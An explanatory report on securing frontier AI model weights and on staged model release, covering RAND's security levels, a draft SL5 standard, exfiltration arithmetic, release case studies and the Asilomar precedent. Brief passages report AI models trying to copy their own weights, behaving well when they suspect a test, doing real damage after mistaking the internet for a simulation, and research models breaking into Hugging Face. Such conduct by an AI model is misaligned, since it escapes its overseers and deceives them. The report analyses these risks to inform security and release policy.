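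| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount over 100 a year | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priority | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in models serving customers |

The study lists 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary computer attacks, such as exploiting software flaws or stealing passwords. The other five cover attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping on equipment or reaching isolated networks, physical break-ins, compromised suppliers, and bribing, blackmailing or planting employees. Attackers have already used most of these methods. Eight of the 38 are probably beyond the first three classes of attacker but possible for a state, so a company that has worried only about criminals may never have considered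 them.

A thief needs only one route that works. Excellent software security doesn't stop a thief who can bribe an engineer, so RAND asks for independent layers of protection, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting past each layer (an invented figure), two layers would let through 25% of attacks, four would let through 6%, and eight would let through 0.4%. Real layers are seldom fully independent, though, since one administrator's account may open several of them.

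The levels rest on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought that the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others said that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Public evidence can't settle this. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they know about never became public. RAND itself considered SL5 unattainable in 2024. The scale is useful for comparing companies and stating aims, but a company that has implemented every SL4 measure can't be sure that it would withstand the kind of attack SL4 is meant to stop.

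### How the main defences work

The first step is to know where the weights are. In an ordinary research company, copies accumulate as teams study the model, fine-tune it and back it up. A thief will target the copy with the weakest protection. RAND therefore recommends that developers keep all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems, and calls this a precondition for many other defences.

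The next step is to reduce the number of people who can reach those systems. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless this number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut unnecessary or unworkable. A well-designed interface makes cutting access less disruptive. Most researchers who work with a model need to send it inputs, start a fine-tuning job or measure its internal activity, and software can allow all of this without letting them read out the whole weights file.

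Under a two-person rule, nobody can carry out a sensitive operation, such as copying the weights, without a second person's approval. A developer can enforce this mathematically by splitting the encryption key into two parts, neither of which reveals anything alone. The rule works much better when few people have access. Suppose, for illustration, that each authorised person has a 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights, independently of the others. With 30 people, the chance that at least one is willing is 26%, but the chance that at least two are is only 3.6%. With 1,000 people, there are almost certainly at least two. They would still have to find each other, which is risky for both, but a foreign intelligence service could put them in touch.

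Files are routinely encrypted in storage and in transit, but model weights ordinarily have to be decrypted for use because a chip can't compute with encrypted numbers. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the chip. Before it receives the key, the chip has to prove with a cryptographic signature that it is genuine and running approved software. An administrator who controls the rest of the machine then sees only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but in 2024 it wasn't yet ready for everyday use.

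### Limits on outgoing data

The weights of a frontier model are an unusually large secret, and a developer can exploit this by restricting how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. If a model has $p$ parameters stored in $b$ bytes each, and the outgoing connection carries $r$ bits per second, copying the whole file takes

$$t = \frac{8\,p\,b}{r}$$

seconds, since a byte is eight bits. A trillion parameters at one byte each come to $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. At 1 gigabit per second, an ordinary speed for an office network, the copy takes about 2.2 hours, so a thief could start after dinner and finish before midnight. At 1 megabit per second it takes about 93 days.

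Whether the slower connection is fast enough depends on what the model is for. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit per second carries roughly 31,000 tokens of text every second, which is plenty for a research group. A commercial service sending 50 tokens per second to each of a million customers would need about 1.6 gigabits per second, which is enough to move the weights out in 83 minutes.

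RAND reports that experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some called them extremely useful, with little disruption to legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very damaging to that work. The arithmetic suggests that both sides could be right about different systems.

A limit on transfer speed won't stop a thief who is willing to wait 93 days, so somebody also has to monitor the total amount of data transferred. The thief can shorten the wait by compressing the weights. Storing each parameter in half a byte halves the time to 46 days, though the model usually loses some accuracy. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive, so guards have to control which devices enter and leave the room.

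Of the measures in this section, though, this one needs the least forecasting. The developer calculates the limit from the file's size, which follows from the number of parameters and is therefore known before training begins.

### Why the highest level takes years to build

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top security level, SL5, into a specification. It is a preliminary draft, dated March 2026, by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that took advice from security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, among many others. The standard is designed to withstand attackers equivalent to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, who can spend years and up to $1 billion on an attack. The group wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

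The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, more restricted areas called weight enclaves, each in a single building, hold the weights of the most sensitive models. Only tested, cryptographically signed code may run there, and nobody may write programs interactively. Data passing between buildings goes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Hardware limits the data leaving each enclave, and anything too large for that limit has to travel on encrypted drives.

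The rooms follow the American government's rules for handling intelligence secrets. Walls, floor and ceiling form one continuous barrier, and shielding stops radio signals from leaking out. Windows and wireless devices are forbidden, interlocking doors control entry, and two people with the highest clearance must be present at all times. A company can't easily add all this to a finished data centre, so the draft asks it to design the shielding in from the start. Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a state's best efforts. Nevo expects full-scale secure facilities to cost tens of billions of dollars.

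Chips also take years to develop. Thiergart and colleagues want each AI chip to protect its own memory, even from the computer it is installed in. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for part of this protection, and commercial designs generally aren't meant to withstand physical attacks. An AI company that wants stronger protection has to ask the manufacturer for it while the chip is still being designed.

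The draft sorts employees into five levels of sensitivity, with more background checks and monitoring at each higher level. A private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, and Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough against a state. If it can't, the companies may need classified contracts or new laws, both of which take time.

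A facility that meets SL5 takes years to build, while GPT-4's pretraining took about three months. A developer who waits for a test to show that a model needs SL5 security will start building years too late, and a thief may already have copied the weights. This is the best argument for fixing the control before the model is known. It holds even for someone who thinks neural networks are predictable, unless their capability forecasts look several years ahead.

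Nevo proposes small pilot facilities that can run models but not pretrain them. These could also take in a model that unexpectedly proves critical after training. Moving the model there would be much better than doing nothing, but it would protect only against thefts that happen after the move.

The draft standard reserves SL5 for models that pass a capability threshold set by the company, so its use is a capability-triggered safeguard. A capability test can determine which models go into the secure facility, but only if someone decided to build that facility years earlier.

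Some of the drawbacks are still unclear. If large transfers between buildings have to be carried on physical drives, training one model across several data centres may become impossible or require very different methods. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that couriers could exchange the results of reinforcement learning once a day. They invite evidence that encrypted long-distance connections could be made safe enough, because the question is so important.

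Companies will probably spend too little on security if left to themselves. Nevo points out that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if somebody steals its model, and that heavy spending puts it behind any rival that spends less. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by the Institute for Security and Technology, which houses the group behind the draft, says that today's best practice falls short of SL5 and that companies are on track to automate AI research before they reach it. SL5 would then come too late for the case that the draft gives as the main reason to want it, a company close to automating AI research.

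### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it was delaying pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training, and wanted time to improve its alignment work and the protection of its weights. It has set up highly restricted computing clusters to train and run its most sensitive models. It also says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and is replacing outside software with its own, partly written by its model Claude. More than 100 additional employees are moving to safety projects.

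These are all Anthropic's own claims, from Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development. Amodei says no incident, or credible suspicion of one, prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying the company could wait longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, questions how outsiders could verify the delay. Only Anthropic saw the original schedule, only Anthropic will see training start, and the company decides for itself when its security is good enough. The announcement also came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. But the post notes that Anthropic had already told investors on 26 October, in its stock market listing filing, that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month to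 protect its weights against theft. A false statement in that filing would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that the company moved some part of its schedule.

That establishes a delay, but not how secure the weights are now. The 18,000 repaired issues are hard to interpret because they could range from trivial mistakes to serious vulnerabilities, and a count of repairs doesn't show how many flaws remain. Having two teams search independently and compare their lists would be more informative. If the second team mostly finds the same flaws as the first, few are probably left, whereas two long lists with little in common would suggest that many remain.

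A company that delays pretraining for security reasons acts before it has a model to test. It presumably expects the model to be more capable than the last one, but it doesn't need to know in what way.

Amodei considers six weeks a substantial sacrifice because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. This is the competitive pressure that Nevo describes. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, so investors don't seem to have been alarmed, although Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for unrelated reasons.

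### What secure weights leave open

Even perfect protection against copying the weights would not stop misuse by people who are allowed to use the model. A customer who gets around the model's refusals doesn't need the weights, and neither does an employee with a legitimate login. Anthropic treats this kind of misuse as a separate problem. Johnson reports that the company also paused the general release of some new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests.

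A rival can also steal the knowledge used to build a model without taking its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's framework to the methods and design knowledge that make AI systems better. It lists 44 ways to steal these insights and proposes five security levels for them. Unlike weights, which are a file that a company can lock up, insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, and somebody can pass one on in a brief conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen.

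Limits on outgoing data are useless for protecting training methods, because a page of text is only about 3,000 bytes, which a connection of 1 megabit per second carries in a fortieth of a second. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, in which each employee learns only the part of the method that the job requires. At the higher security levels, this means isolated workplaces and restrictions on travel, remote work and communication, which would be a drastic change for researchers used to discussing ideas informally. Losing only the methods is less serious than losing the weights, because the thief still has to pay for the training run, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards.

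A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. If DeepSeek's 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, they would total 32 billion bytes, about 3% of the size of the trillion-parameter model above. The connection that would take 93 days to transmit that model's weights could transmit the examples in three days.

A distilled model is usually weaker than the original. A company can make distillation harder by watching for customers who ask suspiciously many questions, but it can't prevent it entirely while it still sells the model's answers. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for developers to secure their systems against insiders as well as outsiders, and to have channels for reporting distillation attacks to a government agency. RAND's experts mostly agreed that nobody knows how well AI-specific defences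 work.

### How much time secrecy buys

Even if nobody steals or imitates a model, other developers will eventually build one as good. Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to twelve months, according to Mathur. Many of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight, so the same figure roughly indicates how soon anyone can download something comparable. This is one executive's estimate, and he has a stake in the matter. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* quotes him as writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The gap can also vary widely by subject. For example, a rival might catch up in programming within three months but take two years in virology.

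A thief's lead over rival developers may begin before a model is released. Tech Trenches cites a post in which Amodei said that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. If a rival needs six to twelve months after release to match the model, a thief who copied the weights in February would have been ten to sixteen months ahead of that rival.

A delay of several months helps a lot against some hazards. If a model is very good at finding flaws in software, its developer can use the time to help others repair the most important ones before attackers have a similar model. The delay helps less against biological weapons, because a society doesn't become resistant to a new pathogen in a year, so secrecy only postpones the danger.

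A secure building can be worth years of work even though it provides less than a year of secrecy for each model, because it protects every model the company trains in it. As older models lose their value to a thief, newer ones replace them, and the company keeps its lead for as long as its security holds and it stays ahead in research.

### What the developer has to guess

A company can easily decide to protect a model's weights without knowing what the model can do. It doesn't need a list of hazards, and if it sells access to the model, it already has a commercial reason to guard the weights. It can also still publish them later. A developer who intends to publish the weights from the start can't use this control.

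To choose the level of protection, a developer mostly has to estimate which thieves to expect and what they can do. A foreign intelligence service knows no more than the developer about the abilities of an unfinished model, so it has to go by signs such as the company's reputation and the size of its computing clusters, which the developer can also see. Such services also have a long record of cyber operations. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 of them in 2011. A leading company training its largest model yet should assume that capable states are interested.

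SL5 is too expensive and inconvenient to use for every model, so a company has to decide which models need it, and that decision depends on their abilities. RAND mentions the option of applying strict measures by default to a potentially risky model until somebody has assessed it. That seems right, since the developer can relax the protection if tests are reassuring, but can't recover stolen weights if the model turns out to be dangerous. Somebody still has to decide which models are potentially risky, and the size of the training run is probably the best available guide.

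Once the protection is in place, how well it works depends much more on the attackers' skill than on what the model knows about chemistry or persuasion. The main exception is a model that tries to copy its own weights out. Thiergart and colleagues regard this as a form of insider threat and expect defences against state attackers to cover much of it, but their first draft has no measures specifically for such a model. Isolation also has the same weaknesses here as in any other sandbox.

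AI is also making attackers more capable. Nevo warns that it will increasingly strengthen those with few resources. If so, a criminal gang could mount an attack that once required a government, and a company at SL3 would be less safe than before even if its defenses stayed the same. If Anthropic could find 18,000 issues in its own systems, an intruder with a similar model could look for them too. Physical limits should hold up better than software. A cable that can carry only 1 megabit per second carries no more than that however skilled the attacker is, although the attacker may find another way to get the weights out.

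## Releasing a model in stages

A developer who has kept a model's weights secure still has to decide who may use the model and when. In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group and widens access step by step. If something goes wrong early, it affects fewer people, and the developer can fix the problem before giving more people access.

### From internal use to published weights

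Companies divide the steps in different ways, but the usual order is roughly this:

| Step | Who can use the model | Can the developer withdraw it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal use | Employees, and programs the company runs | Yes |
| Selected partners | Chosen organisations, such as outside testers or security firms | Yes |
| Monitored service | Approved customers, with limits on what they may ask for | Yes |
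| General access | Anyone who signs up | Yes, but many customers may depend on it by then |
| Published weights | Anyone who downloads them | No |

At every stage up to general access, the developer keeps the weights and can still block requests or close accounts. Toby Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access in a 2022 paper of that name.

A company can withdraw a hosted model quickly, as Anthropic did in June 2026. As Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers.

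An order of that kind would not have worked on published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) accepts that nobody can contain a model once its weights are published, and proposes releasing open-weight models in tiers. Because publication can't be reversed, a developer who holds the weights back keeps the option of publishing them later.

Even a hosted model has effects that remain after its developer switches it off. Customers keep the answers they saved, including any they used to train their own models, and programs the model wrote keep running. The largest of these effects can come from internal use, because a model that helped build its successor may have influenced it in ways nobody noticed.

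### Dates and evidence

A developer can begin each stage of a release on a fixed date or wait for evidence. With fixed dates, employees might use every new model for the first two weeks and partners for the next six, whatever the tests show. If the developer waits for evidence, access might stay limited to partners until tests show that outsiders can't easily get past the model's refusals.

A staged release is a capability-independent safeguard only if it follows a set timetable. A release that moves forward based on evidence is capability-triggered, because the length of each stage depends on what testers find. The purpose of both is to learn about the model while few people are exposed to it.

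Thinking Machines Lab wants developers to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. It suggests intermediate steps such as a monitored service, fine-tuning on the developer's own computers, and early access for vetted defenders. It also wants developers to move through these steps quickly, because lessons about defence go out of date as models improve.

Releasing a model on a timetable can reveal hazards that testing misses, because testers mostly find the hazards they look for, while a few weeks of ordinary use may turn up one that nobody had listed. But the next stage begins on the set date even if nobody has been paying attention, so a timetable is only useful if somebody monitors what happens and has the authority to stop the release.

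### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI made staged release well known with GPT-2, the language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text, which was new at the time. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it published only the smallest of four versions.

| Date in 2019 | Version published | Size compared with the previous one |
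| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million | 2.9 times |
| August | 774 million | 2.2 times |
| November | 1.5 billion | 2.0 times |

OpenAI had no fixed timetable for the releases. Before each one, it considered how easily people could produce convincing text with the next size, whether it had seen misuse, and how soon somebody else would publish a similar model. It also gave the larger versions to selected research groups before publishing them.

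OpenAI reported its findings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) and an accompanying announcement. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The last increase was small, which made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideology. OpenAI's software for detecting the full model's text caught about 95% of it, which the company didn't consider good enough to rely on alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

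This last finding is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI published weights at every step. It could read online forums and ask its partners, but it couldn't see what people did with copies on their own computers. A hosted service would have given it much better evidence.

Each stage also released a larger model, while most staged releases today give the same model to more people. OpenAI therefore had to assume that the next version would resemble the last one and be only somewhat better. The credibility scores fit that assumption, but GPT-3's sudden improvement at arithmetic a year later shows that the assumption can be wrong.

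In August, before OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own replica, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. After that, OpenAI's delay could no longer keep such a model from anyone who wanted one. GPT-2 didn't cause the feared flood of fake news, but it's impossible to tell whether the nine-month delay helped or the model was too weak to do much damage.

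### What a clean trial shows

Suppose a developer gives a model to some partners, who run 10,000 sessions without a serious failure. Let $p$ be the probability of a serious failure in any one session. If the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

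For 10,000 sessions, the bound is about 3 in 10,000. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the trial can't rule out any rate below the bound. A popular service could run a billion sessions, and a failure rate at the bound would then produce about 300,000 serious failures.

The developer would first need three billion sessions without a failure to lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion sessions, so the trial would have to be three times as large as the use it was meant to protect.

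The same formula gives a simple way to plan the steps. If a clean stage has $n$ sessions and the next has $k$ times as many, the expected number of failures in the next stage, at the upper bound, is

$$kn \times \frac{3}{n} = 3k.$$

A developer who expands use tenfold each time should be prepared for up to about 30 failures in the next stage, whether the last one had a thousand sessions or a million, because the size of the earlier stage cancels out. The earlier figure of 300,000 came from expanding use by a factor of 100,000, from 10,000 sessions to a billion. Gradual expansion therefore limits the damage from a common fault, provided that someone notices the first few failures and stops the expansion.

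A developer may be able to tolerate thirty embarrassing answers but not thirty serious cyberattacks. If even one failure would be a catastrophe, no practical series of steps can make the bound low enough, so the developer has to rely on something other than a clean record.

All this assumes that later use resembles earlier use, which it usually doesn't when the earlier users are selected partners. A developer chooses partners partly because they are trustworthy. Suppose one public session in 100,000 comes from somebody who wants to build a weapon, and no partner's session does. A billion public sessions would then include 10,000 from such people, and the trial would provide no evidence about those sessions, however many more the same partners ran.

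Public sessions aren't independent of one another. If one person finds a wording that gets past the model's refusals and posts it online, thousands of others can use it the same day. The failure rate can then rise from near zero to a high level without any change in the model.

### Restricted releases in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't make it generally available. As Thinking Machines Lab summarises the concern, Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and written working exploits without human guidance. A limited release gave some defenders a head start on fixing them.

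Anthropic's system card, the document describing the model and its tests, added that the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this decision. Anthropic chose to restrict the model because of the test results, but another company with the same results could have released it. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that holding Mythos back had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

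OpenAI moved much faster with GPT-6 Astra. According to its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company began on 3 September with a limited set of organisations and planned to reach paying ChatGPT users and software developers "over the coming days". A stage that lasts days can reveal a fault that many users quickly run into, but leaves little time to repair other people's software.

OpenAI relied more on restricting what people could use Astra for. The public version refuses advanced requests about hacking, and the company planned to extend access with looser restrictions through a separate programme called Daybreak. Most customers can therefore use the model for ordinary work without waiting, but the protection depends on the refusals and on the software that detects such requests. Outsiders had no accounts for Mythos Preview, so they could not try to get around any safeguards in it.

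On the evening of 3 December, DeepSeek, whose models are among the best-known open-weight ones, posted a summary of its risk policy on its website that set out conditions for the irreversible last step. The document had disappeared by the next day. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), an article from a Chinese news site, describes the contents from copies that users had saved.

DeepSeek assesses published weights and its hosted service separately, and tests any model it intends to publish without the service's safeguards. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and the results place the model at one of three levels:

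| Level | How the model compares with others | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | Routine assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading models in the field | A further "red line" analysis before the decision |
| L3 | At or above a leading reference model in some area of risk | No release unless the analysis finds, and the company records, a sufficient margin of safety |

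The red-line analysis covers where people will use the model, who might misuse it and what it would let them do. It draws on a framework by the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, replace the model with another version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). An internal ethics committee oversees the policy.

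This is progress for DeepSeek, which appeared to have done no safety testing before releasing its V3.2 model a year earlier, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. It is also unusual in China. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news article, cites research firm SemiAnalysis's count of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, of which only 3.6%, or about 31, had published safety test results. But DeepSeek records the safety margin internally, so outsiders can't check it, and the company admits that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. The document is also no longer on the website, so it is unclear whether the policy is still in force.

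Another weakness of the first two levels is that they compare a model with other open-weight models instead of a fixed amount of danger. If a careless company publishes a dangerous model, a DeepSeek model that ranks just below it could be about as dangerous and need only a routine assessment. Thinking Machines Lab used a similar comparison for its Inkling models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to see how harmful they could become. It then concluded that publishing them was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open-weight models.

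This makes some sense, because withholding a model does little good if people can download an equivalent. But a long series of releases, each slightly more dangerous than the last, can add up to a large increase in danger that no assessor would have approved in one step.

### A waiting period inside the company

Anthropic's trial rule of November 2026 delays one of the company's own uses of a model, whereas most stages delay outsiders' access. For the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" (quoted in Häggström 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*), Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety and alignment work are exempt. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presents the company's voluntary measures, including this rule,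 as experiments, not permanent commitments.

The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI models improves the next. If a new model has a hidden fault, two weeks give its developers some chance to find it before the model helps design a successor. Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier company, which an agency could extend substantially.

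The extra time tightens the bound for clean trials. If Anthropic's employees ran 5,000 sessions a day with a new model (an invented figure), 14 days without a serious failure would give an upper bound of about 4.3 failures per 100,000 sessions, and 90 days would give about 0.7. The longer period also gives researchers time to follow up odd results, which may matter more than the tighter bound.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much such rules would slow AI development. He uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where he works, to predict when AI will fully automate AI research and when it will be able to do nearly all white-collar work.

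| Rule | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and they assume companies keep applying the rule as AI research speeds up. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, Lifland also assumes, generously, that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The delay grows because each new generation has to wait again. By contrast, he estimates Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since the company's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate.

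Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, considers 14 days absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic is six generations away from a model it can't control, and that no progress happens during the waiting periods. The rule would then delay that model by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He wants the company to stop altogether, and objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. Lifland's estimates of the delay are lower, partly because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so each two-week wait delays progress by less than two weeks.

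In *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen the waiting period over time. He also argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from being used immediately to work on the next one. That is true, though it is a modest aim. METR had found earlier that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, so the rule postpones a use that is already important.

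The exemption for safety work is hard to apply in practice. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model a better research assistant. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. The company could make the rule firmer by giving login credentials for the new model only to its safety teams, but somebody would still have to decide what those teams may do with the model.

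### What stages miss

Some harms take too long to appear during a trial. A model might write a program with a subtle flaw that an attacker discovers two years later, after thousands of companies have copied the program. People who rely on a model for advice may gradually lose the habit of checking its answers. A three-month trial will not detect either problem, however many sessions it includes.

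Early partners also use a model for their own purposes. Software maintainers will learn a lot about how well it finds bugs but almost nothing about how it treats a lonely teenager. Thinking Machines Lab partly addressed this by choosing outside testers with different specialities, including one who specialised in risks to vulnerable users. This works for uses the developer can anticipate, but the many players of AI Dungeon found uses for GPT-3 that its makers had not thought of.

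A model may behave differently when it appears to be under test. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 still believed it was in a simulation after finding evidence that it was connected to the live internet. The belief was mistaken, and the model did real damage. Staged release is more vulnerable to the opposite case, in which a model behaves well because it mistakes an early stage for a test, then changes when it concludes that its work is real. Ordinary use by partners is a better check than a laboratory test because the work is real and harder for the model to distinguish from later use. The check is still incomplete, since a capable model might notice who its users are or how closely people are watching.

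Staged release also comes too late to prevent harm that happens before outsiders have access. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were research models that the company didn't plan to release. In Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the forecaster Peter Wildeford points out that AI companies have internal models more powerful than their public ones. Holding back a public release does nothing about these internal models and may lengthen the time in which only the company knows what they can do.

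A developer can treat internal use as a stage with its own limits. Amodei's proposed law would require a risk assessment when a company starts to train a frontier model or to use it internally. Anthropic has postponed the full internal deployment of one model. A developer could start with a small team of internal users with few permissions, which is much easier to arrange for employees than for the public.

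### Who gets access first

Restricting a powerful model gives an advantage to whoever is allowed to use it. Thinking Machines Lab worries that, without strong open-weight models, the expertise needed to train and run AI will concentrate in a few laboratories, leaving everyone else less able to understand, adapt or govern it. DeepSeek argues that open weights let outsiders examine a model's behaviour, let organisations keep their data on their own computers, and reduce dependence on a single supplier. The American export order illustrates the last point, since companies around the world lost a tool they were using because of a dispute between one developer and one government.

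Staged release can make this worse if the developer picks the partners. A bank with early access to a model like Mythos Preview can repair its systems months before a smaller rival, and a government with early access can use the same model for spying. The developer has access longer than anyone else.

One reply is that outsiders can study a model closely without its weights. Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with independent evaluators of the kind Amodei wants the law to require. Such access can help outsiders oversee the company, but it wouldn't give a small business or a poor country control over the technology it uses.

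Publishing weights may also spread power less widely than its supporters hope. Anyone can download a large model, but running it for many users takes expensive chips, so the biggest benefits still go to organisations that have them. Attackers benefit too, and some need to run only one copy. But open-weight models do give universities and small companies abilities they couldn't build themselves, and a restriction that lasts for years would hurt them a lot.

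The complaint is much stronger against an indefinite restriction than against one of a few months. A fixed timetable helps because a developer who has promised to widen access on a certain date can't keep finding reasons to keep a profitable lead. Under an evidence rule, the developer usually judges the evidence. Outside evaluators could judge it instead, but someone would have to decide who appoints them.

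### The size and length of each step

A developer can decide to release a model in stages without knowing anything about its abilities. Choosing the first users is harder because the best choice depends on what the model can do. Software maintainers are the obvious partners for a model that is good at hacking, and hospitals or virologists for one that is good at biology. If nobody knows which abilities are dangerous, a small but varied group is more likely to discover them than a group from a single field.

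A developer can also set a fixed timetable without a forecast for the particular model, and the formula for clean trials helps to set the pace. But the developer has to decide how many failures are acceptable, which depends on how bad they might be. The formula gives no good answer if the developer can't rule out a catastrophe. To set the length of a stage, the developer also has to guess how long harms take to appear. Past software and past models offer some guidance on everyday faults, but very little on a model that helps to design its own successor.

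Staged release works best when faults are frequent, quick to appear and easy to notice, and the developer can switch the service off. It works worst against a model that needs only one opportunity to cause harm, or one that can behave well until the trial ends. Once the developer publishes the weights, no further stages are possible, and only protections built into the model remain, such as the effects of filtering its training data.

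## Containment set before the hazard was known: recombinant DNA and lunar samples

In the 1970s, molecular biologists agreed on rules for moving genes between species before anyone knew whether the results would be harmful. A few years earlier, NASA had quarantined returning astronauts and Moon rocks in case they carried microbes. As far as anyone knows, neither danger was real, but the biologists' rules would have contained one much better than NASA's quarantine.

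### The moratorium and Asilomar

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different sources. They typically attach a gene from one organism to a vector, a piece of DNA that can copy itself inside a cell, and put the result into a host such as the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacterium then copies the gene whenever it divides. By 1973, researchers could do this with genes from species that never exchange them in nature. Some worried that they might accidentally create a bacterium that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics.

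In July 1974, a committee under Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, published a letter asking scientists to put off two kinds of experiment. As the history *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes them, one gave bacteria resistance to a drug that their species did not already resist, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small DNA molecules that bacteria carry. According to the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), the pause was to last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules from spreading. Scientists could meet the second condition without knowing how dangerous the molecules were.

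The biologists faced a problem very similar to the one the unpredictability argument raises. *Trust in Science* quotes Philippe Kourilsky, who attended the conference that followed, asking how anyone could find out about the hazards "without experimenting". If only experiments could measure the danger, and experiments were too dangerous to run until someone had measured it, the work could never start.

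In February 1975, 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by the organisers Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), gave "ignorance" as the reason for caution. The organisers recommended that most experiments go ahead, with containment matched as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They expected the first estimates to be "difficult and intuitive", so they wanted standards to start high and change as knowledge improved.

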